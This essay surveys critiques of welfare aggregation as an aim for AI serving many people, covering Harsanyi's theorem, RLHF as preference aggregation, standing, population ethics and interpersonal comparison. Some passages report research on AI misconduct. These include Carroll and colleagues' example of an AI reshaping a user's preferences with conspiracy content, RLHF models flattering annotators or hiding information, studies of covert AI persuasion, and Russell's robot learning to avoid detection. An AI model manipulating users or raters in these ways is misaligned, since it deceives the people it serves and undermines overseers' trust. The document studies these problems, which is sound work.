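# Critiques of welfare aggregation as an aim for AI that serves many people

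## How an AI could be made to pursue everyone's welfare

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act on what people want or value. In much of the research, one person gives instructions to one machine. Serving a whole population is harder because people want incompatible things, so almost anything the system does will suit some of them better than others. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it takes account of everyone it affects.

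Welfare aggregation is one proposal for social alignment. It borrows the social welfare function from economics, a rule that scores outcomes for a group by how its members fare or what they prefer. The AI then picks the outcome with the highest score. Korinek and Balwit describe a utilitarian function, which adds up everyone's utilities with equal weight, and a Rawlsian one (after the philosopher John Rawls), which looks only at the worst-off person. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), a comparison of utilitarian and contractualist ways of settling disagreements, reports that most attempts at value aggregation in AI use some version of the utilitarian sum or take a majority vote.

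Suppose an AI must choose between policies X and Y for a population of three people, Ana, Ben and Cal. For each policy, it estimates each person's utility, a number for how strongly that person prefers the policy. It then multiplies each utility by a weight (1 in every case here), adds the results for each policy, and picks the policy with the larger total.

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
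| Ana | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cal | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The AI picks X, whereas a vote would pick Y, two to one, because Ana has slightly more at stake than Ben and Cal combined and a vote ignores how much each person has at stake. Defenders of aggregation consider this sensitivity to stakes its main attraction. However, it assumes that Ana's 1 and Ben's 0.4 are on the same scale, although utilities have no common unit.

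### Russell's case for the sum

In *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) defends the proposal. He wants machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. These machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour, and they have no values of their own to impose. Russell compares such a machine to a chef who learns to cook different dishes for different palates, and thinks it could in principle hold eight billion preference models, one for each person on Earth.

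People often object that humanity shares no single set of values to put into a machine. In Nathan Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell answers a version of this objection from Gardels, an editor. Russell argues that an AI maximising the sum of everyone's utilities reflects plural values automatically, because an action that affects only Chinese people will follow their preferences, and likewise for Americans. When an action affects both groups, somebody has to make trade-offs, as they would if the United Nations were choosing.

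Russell argues that a machine's objective must itself include the preferences of people other than its owner. In his example, a household robot, Robbie, discovers that its owner, Harriet, has double-booked her wedding anniversary and a meeting with the secretary-general, and it fixes the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Making Harriet liable for the damage would mostly teach Robbie to avoid detection. Banning each abuse by law would leave Robbie free to find legal ones, such as cutting in line at the supermarket whenever possible. Russell offers adding up everyone's preferences with equal weights as one plausible way to include them in the objective.

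Russell treats the formula as unfinished. He argues that nobody would buy a perfectly impartial robot, because Robbie the robot would leave its hungry owner, Harriet, without dinner to go and help people in Somalia. His remedy is to give the robot some extra loyalty to its owner, perhaps in proportion to the price paid, which means any particular robot would weigh people's welfare unequally. Three years later, *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) still listed aggregation across people among the open research problems.

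The Robbie examples make a good case that an AI must take other people into account. They don't show that it must add up everyone's welfare, since a machine that protected the worst-off or obeyed a list of rights would also leave the plane alone. Russell relies on a theorem to justify adding.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians went a long time without an argument for the adding-up part of their doctrine. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, tell the history, Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all took it for granted, and the economist John Harsanyi finally argued for it. The result dates from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, who reject the aggregation programme, set out the version that its supporters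 apply to AI. It has four assumptions:

- Each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility.
- So does the AI's ranking of options.
- The people and the AI assign the same probabilities to events.
- If every person prefers one option to another, the AI ranks it higher too.

The AI's utility function must then have the form

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where uᵢ is the utility of person i and the weights wᵢ stay fixed whatever the outcome. Mongin (1994) states the theorem with an added constant, which makes no difference to the ranking, and with a condition about indifference in place of the one about preference: when nobody cares which of two options comes about, the planner doesn't either.

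The expected-utility axioms are conditions for consistent preferences. One of them, transitivity, requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A person who satisfies all the axioms behaves as if they assigned a number to every outcome and chose the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. These numbers are the uᵢ. If Ben's scale runs from 0 for policy X to 1 for the best outcome he can imagine, his 0.4 for Y means that he is indifferent between Y and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of that best outcome and a 60 percent chance of X.

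If the AI follows the axioms, the score it gives a gamble must be the average of the scores it gives the gamble's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A coin toss between X and Y must therefore score exactly halfway between the two.

Under Mongin's unanimity condition, if two options give every person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them and so is the AI. Its score can therefore depend only on the list of individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between X and Y, Ana expects 0.5, Ben 0.2 and Cal 0.25, halfway between their utilities for X and for Y, and the AI's score must be halfway between its scores for X and Y too. A function that meets this requirement for every such mixture is linear, so the score is a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*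 (2023) presents the theorem in this way. It also gives a reason for using only the indifference condition, which allows negative weights: if everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, the designers may want the AI to prefer the opposite of what the sociopath prefers.

It helps to watch another rule fail. Suppose the AI scores each final outcome by its worst-off person, and averages those scores over a gamble. Give it a third option, Z, which yields 0.1 to everyone for certain. X and Y each leave somebody at 0, so the coin toss scores 0 and Z scores 0.1. The AI chooses Z, although Ana, Ben and Cal would all rather have the toss. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* presses this point against people who dislike sums: any alternative can lead an AI to a choice that is worse for every member of the population. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal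 to have an AI act on what humanity would wish if it knew more and thought faster.)

Someone who favors the worst-off can repair the rule by working out each person's expected utility before looking for the lowest. The toss then scores 0.2 and Z stays at 0.1. But X and Y still score 0, so the AI now ranks a coin toss above both of its possible outcomes, which the expected-utility axioms forbid. The theorem's support for the weighted sum depends on whether this is a defect. Somebody who thinks a toss is fairer than handing the prize to either side won't find the ranking irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory at all, and a reader who agrees with them has no reason to accept the weighted sum because of the theorem.

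Russell points out that Harsanyi assumed shared beliefs without saying so. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that when beliefs differ, people can agree on a policy that no fixed weights on their utilities would produce. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets utility 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. Before the cake arrives, both prefer the policy "all to Alice if red, all to Bob if green" to an even split, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the policy and only 20 from the split. But if the two weights add up to 1, giving Alice everything maximises the weighted sum only when her weight is at least two thirds, and giving Bob everything does so only when her weight is at most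 one third.

Critch and Russell prove that the weights must shift over time toward whichever person's beliefs better predicted what the robot observes. Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which everyone agrees about the facts. An AI could ignore the disagreement and use its own forecast, but with equal weights it would then split the cake, rejecting a policy that both owners prefer given their own beliefs. People who disagree about vaccines or interest rates are in Alice and Bob's position, so the assumption that everyone agrees about the facts will often fail.

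Even where all four assumptions hold, the theorem does not settle the choice between X and Y, because it requires weights but doesn't specify them. If Ana's weight is lowered from 1 to 0.8, Y wins by 0.9 to 0.8. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) observes that a modern version of the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights. To do so, it would have to give the scale of each person's utilities a meaning that the axioms don't supply. Harsanyi defended equal weights with a separate argument, in which the chooser has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an early explicit design, stipulates equal weights by having each person contribute between 0 and 1 to the average, on the model of one person, one vote. It concedes that adding people's values has no rigorous basis, but argues that a powerful AI built on a single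 person's values would make that person a dictator.

The theorem also doesn't specify who is on the list from 1 to n. Adding a fourth person with 0.2 for Y and 0 for X would give Y the highest total instead of X. Standing, meaning who gets counted at all, has to be decided on other grounds.

### What the numbers measure

Welfare is how well a person's life goes. A preference is a ranking of outcomes, whatever the reason for it. A moral judgement is a view about what ought to happen. Any of these could be the u in Harsanyi's formula, and the totals can differ. Suppose that Ben gains nothing from policy Y and supports it only because he thinks it fairer to Cal. Total preference for Y is still 0.9, but total welfare from it is 0.5. Suppose also that Ana and Cal agree that Y is fairer, though Ana wants X for herself. All three now judge that Y ought to happen, but an AI that adds up preferences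 picks X.

In Russell's model of altruism, a person's utility is their own well-being plus a "caring factor" times the other person's. If Alice is selfish and Bob cares about her with a factor of 0.5, their utilities add up to 1.5 times Alice's well-being plus 1 times Bob's. The machine therefore favours Alice because Bob cares about her. Russell accepts this result and points out that Bob, in this model, would resist any transfer back to himself. That is a fair answer if preferences are what matters, but it won't satisfy someone who wanted the machine to look after Bob.

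The answer rests on what Harsanyi called preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them. Harsanyi allowed that short-term desires can contradict deeper preferences, so even on this view an AI can't simply add up whatever people say or click. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term elicited preferences for the answers that a training method actually collects. In their example, most users may well say yes when asked whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Adding up the answers gives a reasonable estimate of immediate enjoyment, but a poor estimate of what the same users would favour once they weighed the legal and moral considerations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would treat such answers as evidence about what designers care about, and choose the aggregation rule accordingly.

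### Aggregation already in use

Developers of language models already aggregate preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people choose one over the other. Training then pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. When annotators disagree, the single score has to combine their preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give any answer any score, the learned scores rank answers by the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method. An answer's rank then depends on how often a randomly drawn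 annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival, not on total utility.

With only two options, the Borda rule is a majority vote. Suppose three annotators, Ana, Ben and Cal, compare answers X and Y, and each always chooses the one they prefer. Ana prefers X, while Ben and Cal prefer Y. Y wins two thirds of the comparisons, so the standard reward model scores it higher by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If Ana's utility for X rose from 1 to 100, the learned scores would not change, because she would still choose X.

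Real annotators are less consistent, and the usual statistical model assumes that they are least consistent when they care least, so their choices carry some information about intensity. Under that model, with the example's utilities, Ana chooses X 73 percent of the time, while Ben and Cal choose Y 60 and 62 percent of the time. X now wins overall, with 50.3 percent. If every utility gap in the formula is doubled, which makes all three more decisive, Y wins with 51.3 percent, even though the ratio of X's total utility to Y's is unchanged. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the utility gap, two populations can produce identical comparison data and differ in total utility. They also report that one comparison per annotator is too few, but that two can, under mild structural conditions, reveal enough to optimise any social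 welfare function a designer chooses.

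## Whose preferences count, and what if the AI changes them

Adding a fourth person changed the winner in the example, so someone has to decide who is included before the AI adds up preferences. The people affected can't settle this by voting because, as Baum (2020) points out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, a vote can't decide who may vote in it. American women, for example, first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that designers must decide at the start whose preferences count and cannot "let the AI figure it out".

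The sum leads to the same circularity. Suppose the AI uses it to decide whether to count the fourth person, Dee, whose 0.2 for policy Y tips the choice from X to Y. Ana, Ben and Cal together get 1.0 if Dee is left out and 0.9 if she is counted, so the three-person sum favours leaving her out. With Dee included, the totals are 1.0 and 1.1, so the four-person sum favours counting her. Each sum supports the list of people it was calculated from, and the arithmetic gives no reason to start from one list rather than the other.

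Having to decide whose preferences count undermines the hope that aggregation lets designers avoid imposing their own values. But it doesn't favour any particular alternative, because a designer who writes fixed principles into an AI also has to decide whom those principles protect, as Baum accepts.

Designers can also decide who has standing without noticing. In Baum's example, a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers gives standing only to them, even though its pollution affects everyone else. Elections leave out children, and about a quarter of humanity is under 15, but children at least have parents who vote.

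### Future people

Nobody can ask future people what they want. An AI could count them indirectly, through living people's concern for the future, but the size of that concern depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which the discount rates for future gains and losses ran from −6 percent, which makes the future more valuable than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Proxies could also speak for future people, but someone would have to choose the proxies.

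A deeper difficulty is that the AI's choices affect how many people will exist. With a fixed population, maximising total welfare and maximising average welfare lead to the same choice, because dividing every total by the same number of people leaves their order unchanged. It also doesn't matter where zero is set on the welfare scale. When the population size varies, the choice between total and average matters, and so does the zero point.

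If a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it is worth zero, and Ana, Ben and Cal each have a life worth 10, their total is 30. A future containing 400 people with lives worth 0.1 has a total of 40, so an AI maximising the total would choose it. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion: if populations are ranked by total welfare, then for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better.

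Maximising average welfare avoids that result but produces a worse one. Suppose the AI must add to the original three either ten people with decent lives worth 3 each or one person in torment at −10. Adding the ten would lower the average to 4.6, while adding the tormented person would lower it only to 5, so the AI would create the tormented person.

A cleverer formula won't fix this. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applied to AI a set of theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them starts from four conditions on what makes a population better:

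- **Quality.** Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.
- **Inequality aversion.** If the badly off greatly outnumber the well off, putting everyone at a level in between is at least as good, even if that level is close to the bottom.
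- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that one is better.

Suppose that lives at 1, 2 and 3 are barely worth living and that, by the quality condition, a million people at 100 are at least as good as any population at those levels. Raising the million to 101 and adding a huge crowd at 1 makes the outcome no worse, by dominance addition. Putting everyone at 2 instead is at least as good, by inequality aversion, if the crowd is big enough. Raising everyone to 3 is strictly better, by egalitarian dominance. The huge population at 3 is therefore better than the original million at 100, which contradicts the quality condition, so no scoring function can satisfy all four conditions.

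Eckersley considers several possible solutions. An AI could learn its objective from human choices, but its human supervisors have the same conflicting intuitions, and pooling the preferences of living people risks a "dictatorship of the present". A fixed trade-off between total and average welfare fails when technology allows a much larger population, because the total then far outweighs the average. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, as some philosophers do, is consistent, but Eckersley thinks building that position into a machine would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about it.

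Eckersley instead recommends an objective that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two pairs in the cycle must be unranked, because if only one were, the other rankings would settle it by transitivity. The AI still has to decide what to do when it meets an unranked pair. It could do nothing, ask a human or choose at random, and Eckersley finds none of these ideal.

The theorems apply to any rule that ranks every possible population, not only to rules that add up welfare. They are still a difficulty for a welfare aggregator, which is supposed to score every outcome. An AI that only divides resources among a fixed set of people can ignore them.

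### Animals

Suppose that policy X keeps a hundred hens in cages and makes each of them worse off by 0.01. (Comparing a hen's welfare with a person's is a severe case of the general problem of comparing welfare.) If the AI counts the hens' welfare directly, X drops from 1.0 to 0 and Y wins. If it counts only human concern for the hens, their welfare matters only to the extent that people care about it. If the cages bother Cal enough to lower his utility for X to −0.05, X scores 0.95 and still wins.

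The indirect method is attractive in practice because cows can't state their preferences, and designers would have to make sweeping assumptions to infer utilities from a cow's behaviour or brain scans. But uncertainty about the size of a harm is a poor reason to count it as zero. Baum warns that farm robots which learned only from people could continue the mistreatment of livestock, or make it worse if they replaced farmhands' empathy with farm managers' outlook. Robots that also learned from the animals might find gentler methods or, in the extreme case, conclude that the animals should be freed.

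Counting both the hens and Cal's distress over them is also odd, because the hens enter the sum twice, and animals with human admirers count for more than equally sentient animals without any.

### AI systems

AI systems can answer questions about what they want, so the difficulty with them is how many there can be. Suppose the preferences of ten copies of one program count, and each copy gains 0.05 from Y. Y's total rises from 0.9 to 1.4, which exceeds X's 1.0. Three copies would have been enough to put Y ahead, and making more may only require copying software onto new hardware.

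Baum sees no comfortable answer. Giving the copies standing could let them control the outcome, but refusing it only because they would win looks like apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority denied the black majority the vote. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Baum cites, would never build AIs that merit standing, though that might mean doing without some of the most capable systems.

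Designers could also make the ten copies share one person's weight. Each copy then counts for a tenth, Y scores 0.95, and X wins again. Harsanyi's theorem allows this because it doesn't fix the weights. Sharing the weight seems reasonable if the copies are one agent running in ten places. But if each copy has its own experiences, it's hard to see why it should count for less because others resemble it.

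All of this assumes that the copies have utilities to count. The utilities in Harsanyi's formula require only consistent preferences, which language models can show. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) gave seven models repeated choices between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The functions predicted about 94 percent of the choices held back for testing.

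Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. When judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer compared the texts, those written for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, their text won 76.8 percent of comparisons, so the models were capable of better work.

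Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a model wants anything in a way that guides what it does. The experiment doesn't rule out that a model has welfare, because it measured effort on writing tasks, not experience. But an AI that granted standing to anything with a well-behaved utility function would be doing so on very weak grounds.

### Changing the people in the sum

If the AI counts only the preferences of the living, someone can change the result by killing people who disagree. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, imagines one country that builds a powerful AI to serve everyone alive and another that spends its money on weapons. The second country kills the population of the first, and the AI then serves the killers' values. States have also used fertility policy and forced sterilisation to change the make-up of their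 populations. Baum argues that past killings already bias any count of the living, because Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nature and future generations and would be a larger share of humanity without genocide.

It is usually easier to change what people want. Suppose the AI persuades Ana, so that she now values Y at 1 and X at 0. Y scores 1.9 by her new preferences. By her old ones, Y scores 0.9 and X would have scored 1.0. An AI that judges outcomes by people's later preferences therefore gains 0.9 by persuading Ana, whether or not Y is any better for her. It could do better still by making all three people value X at 1, for a total of 3.0. In general, such an AI does best by finding whatever is easiest to deliver and making everyone want it as much as possible.

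Judging by earlier preferences removes that reward. But suppose nobody manipulates Ana, and she changes her mind after reading about Y and talking to Cal. All three now want Y, yet the AI still picks X, 1.0 to 0.9, because it counts Ana's earlier preference.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), including Russell, who defends the sum, analysed this dilemma for a single user in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard models of a learning agent assume one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues used a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind. Each action by the AI can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same event can earn different rewards depending on which θ is used to evaluate it.

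In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first showing scores −100 by Bob's original preferences, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100 by his new preferences. An AI that adds up rewards as Bob experiences them has a positive total from the third showing on. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and the AI judges by his initial preferences, it shows him the material forever and pulls him back whenever he drifts away.

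Carroll and colleagues compared eight choices of which preferences should do the judging, and found a flaw in each:

| Preferences that judge the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person holds at each moment | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Those the person holds at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Those the person holds at the start | Can block real changes of mind |
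| Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on the AI helping the person develop further |
| Those held at each moment, with a ban on changing their natural course | Often leaves the AI with nothing it may do |
| Those held at each moment, with the AI looking one step ahead | Weakens the AI and still permits quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Makes the designers choose the set |
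| Every set the person could come to hold, none of which may rate the AI's conduct below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Standard RLHF is closest to judging an AI by the preferences people hold after interacting with it, since annotators choose between answers after reading them. A model can therefore score well by flattering annotators or hiding information from them.

The deliberately tiny examples prove that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues were cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends and patients acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count when they change. That reply is fair for a modest assistant with some discretion, but it is weaker for an AI that maximises a total, because such an AI will look for exactly the cases where the rule fails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences which shift with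 time and context can't serve as the target for a broad AI system, and propose the standards of a good assistant instead.

Circumstances also shape people's preferences before an AI does. Poor people sometimes adapt to poverty by wanting less, which philosophers call adaptive preference. Suppose Ben's utility for Y is 0.4 only because he has learned not to hope for much, and would otherwise be 0.6. At 0.6, Y would score 1.1 and the AI would pick it. Instead, the AI picks X, and Ben misses out on Y because his expectations are low.

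*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preference, such as those that follow real deliberation, from changes an AI should ignore. It concludes that designers must understand what caused a change before they can classify it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants with long memories may gain a hidden incentive to make their users more predictable.

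Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, regard some influence as unavoidable and try to limit it. Their AI improves a person's estimated well-being subject to constraints. One constraint, reflective endorsement, caps how much the person may regret the whole course of events when looking back at the end. But if the AI has changed Ana's mind, she will look back with approval, so this constraint can't detect successful manipulation. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want bounds on manipulation, which require somebody to decide what counts as manipulation and how much is too much.

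Baum argues that this decision can't be based on society's aggregate values, because any standard for acceptable influence helps determine those values. The same problem arose in Dee's case.

### Would informed preferences solve it?

A natural reply is to count what people would want if they knew the facts and had thought them through. If the AI won Ana over with lies, her informed preferences haven't changed, so the AI gains nothing from the deception. This works well for plain falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Telling a model to provide only accurate information made it much worse at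 promoting the conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

An AI that tells Ana only true things can still steer her views by choosing which of many facts she hears first. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations for *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The advantage seemed to come from the AI's ability to produce a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

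"Thought through" is just as hard to define. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Few people start out with that view, and Baum doubts that reflection helped here. Designers would also have to decide whether people reflect alone or in groups, and for how long. Informed preferences are still a better target than whatever people say after an AI has influenced them, but designers have to define "informed".

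### How much can an AI change people's minds?

The size of the danger depends partly on how persuadable people are. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside such studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology.

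A field experiment helps explain the gap. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. It moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single openly persuasive conversation, held after eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot, moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez et al. infer that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an open attempt at persuasion.

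This is good evidence against the idea that an assistant quietly changes its users' politics, but it is less reassuring about an AI that governs by adding up preferences. The experimenters' chatbot worked on one issue and only through talk, whereas an AI that sets policy can also change the circumstances in which people form their preferences. It also has to find out what people want, which gives it an ordinary reason to ask them about a policy and start the kind of open conversation that moved people by 21 points.

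## Comparing people's welfare and getting honest reports of it

Once designers have decided whom the AI counts, it still has to put everyone's utilities on one scale. Suppose someone doubles all of Ben's numbers, so that policy Y is worth 0.8 to him instead of 0.4. Ben would still make every choice the same way, including choices between gambles, so the new numbers represent the same preferences. But Y now scores 1.3 against 1.0 for X, so the AI picks Y. Doubling Ben's numbers has the same effect as giving him a weight of 2, so an instruction to weigh everyone equally means nothing until someone has set the size of each person's unit.

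The zero points of people's welfare scales don't matter as long as the population is fixed. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, therefore concludes that a utilitarian has to compare people's gains and losses, but not how well off they are. An AI that looks for the worst-off person also has to compare people, but by how well off they are rather than by the size of their gains.

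In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that because no one can look into another person's mind, "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people" (quoted in List 2002, *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*). He didn't want governments to stop weighing one person's loss against another's gain, but he thought that doing so required a value judgement, which economics could not supply. In a 1938 comment, which appears in a 1997 collection as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with another economist "very slender". The implications are larger for an AI that adds up utilities, because someone has to turn the value judgement into a number before the AI can add anything.

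### Three replies to Robbins

Harsanyi's reply starts from everyday life. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert asks which friend would enjoy it most, and usually has some idea of the answer. To judge Ben's utility, Ana imagines swapping places with him and having his tastes as well as his circumstances. Harsanyi writes this as

Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

where Aᵢ is person i's situation and Rᵢ lists the traits that make i differ from other people, such as genes, education and experience. V stands for the psychological laws that turn the two into utility. Since Rᵢ accounts for every difference between people, V is the same function for everyone and puts them all on one scale.

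Harsanyi admits that nobody knows V well, and that people often misjudge those from other cultures. He replies that a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless. He also accepts that some comparisons may be impossible. For example, if a group of people say they greatly enjoy a kind of abstract art that he does not enjoy, he may never know whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

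More than one V fits the evidence. If a function matches everything Ana, Ben and Cal have ever said and done, then a version that doubles the utility of anyone with Ben's psychology matches it equally well. List accepts this, but compares it to translation, where rival dictionaries can fit everything a speaker says and people still translate by relying on conventions. Designers could likewise decide that certain states count equally for everybody, or assume a fixed link between utility and something they can observe. They could then compare people's utilities, but they would be accepting Robbins's point that evidence alone can't settle how those utilities compare.

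Another reply puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that if utility means the satisfaction of preferences, and has upper and lower limits, there is exactly one right way to compare people. As *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* explains, Hausman's rule gives each person's best outcome a 1 and their worst a 0. Suppose X and Y are the only outcomes, Ana prefers X, and Ben and Cal prefer Y. An AI that adds up their scores will choose Y by 2 to 1, regardless of how much each person has at stake.

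With a wider range of outcomes, the scale depends on extremes that may have nothing to do with the choice. Suppose Ben learns of something twice as good as his previous best outcome. The new outcome now scores 1, so Y falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although Ben feels the same about X and Y. The rule therefore gives people with grand hopes less influence over ordinary decisions. Hausman didn't offer the rule as a solution for utilitarians. List notes that he denied that preference satisfaction is the kind of utility they need.

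Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only full comparability of people's welfare and no comparability. He studied the cases in between. We can tell that the burning of Rome harmed the other Romans more than it could have pleased Nero, even without an exact unit for comparing their welfare. Sen's approach allows a range of units and ranks two outcomes only if the ranking is the same for every unit in the range.

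Suppose each person's numbers could be too high or too low by a factor of two. The AI then can't rank X against Y, because Ana's 1 could be as little as 0.5 and Ben and Cal's combined 0.9 could be as much as 1.8. But it can reject option Z, which gives everyone 0.1, because in moving from X to Z, Ana would lose at least 0.45 and Ben and Cal would gain at most 0.4 between them. This reply seems the most defensible of the three, since it requires no more precision than people have. The AI still has no answer in close cases, as with Eckersley's unranked populations.

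### The price of using rankings alone

Designers could try to avoid the problem by giving the AI only each person's ranking of the options. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that this has a price. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
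- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting shows how things go wrong. Add a fourth policy, W, and suppose people rank it against X and Y like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | W | Y |
| Ben | Y | X | W |
| Cal | W | Y | X |

Ben and Cal prefer Y to X, Ana and Ben prefer X to W, and Ana and Cal prefer W to Y. Each policy loses to another by two votes to one, so the group has no best option. The Borda rule, which standard RLHF approximates, always produces a consistent ranking. But it breaks the second condition, because its ranking of X and Y can depend on where people place W.

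Sen showed that Arrow's theorem still holds if the AI has everyone's full utility function, including how strongly each person feels, but can't compare one person's utility with another's. List explains that once the AI can make these comparisons, the theorem no longer applies, and some rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. The theorem is therefore a poor objection to adding up utilities. It makes comparison more valuable, because an AI that refuses to compare people has to give up one of the conditions.

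Korinek and Balwit draw the stronger conclusion that an AI generally can't get a complete set of social preferences to follow, but this holds only if the AI can't compare utilities. Someone who agrees with Robbins can still use their fallback, in which the AI follows the rankings that nearly everyone accepts, for example that saving lives is good, and leaves contested choices to politics. A two-to-one split over X and Y would count as contested.

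### What people's choices reveal

RLHF may collect even less than a ranking from each person. Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between answers X and Y and chooses by tossing a coin, while in another population half the people love X and hate Y and the other half feel the opposite. If each person makes one comparison, X wins 50 percent of the time in both, so the two populations look the same in the data. Halpern and colleagues point out that this matters to anyone who cares how welfare is spread. An answer worth 2 to everybody has the same average as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but an egalitarian prefers the first.

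The missing information can also reduce the total. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate by how much. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person picks answer x over answer y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The parameter β measures how strongly choices respond to utility. The earlier percentages for Ana, Ben and Cal assumed β = 1. With a higher β, all three would choose the option with higher utility more often. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means people get half the available welfare in the worst case.

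Gölz and colleagues prove that, if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many people take part. The bound is about 1.1 at β = 1 and 2.5 at β = 5. Their proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. At β = 5, for instance, suppose 9 percent of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.04. The minority almost always picks A. The majority picks against it only 55 percent of the time, since it barely cares, and as a result every answer wins half of its comparisons. A's average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other answer, but nothing in the data distinguishes A from the others.

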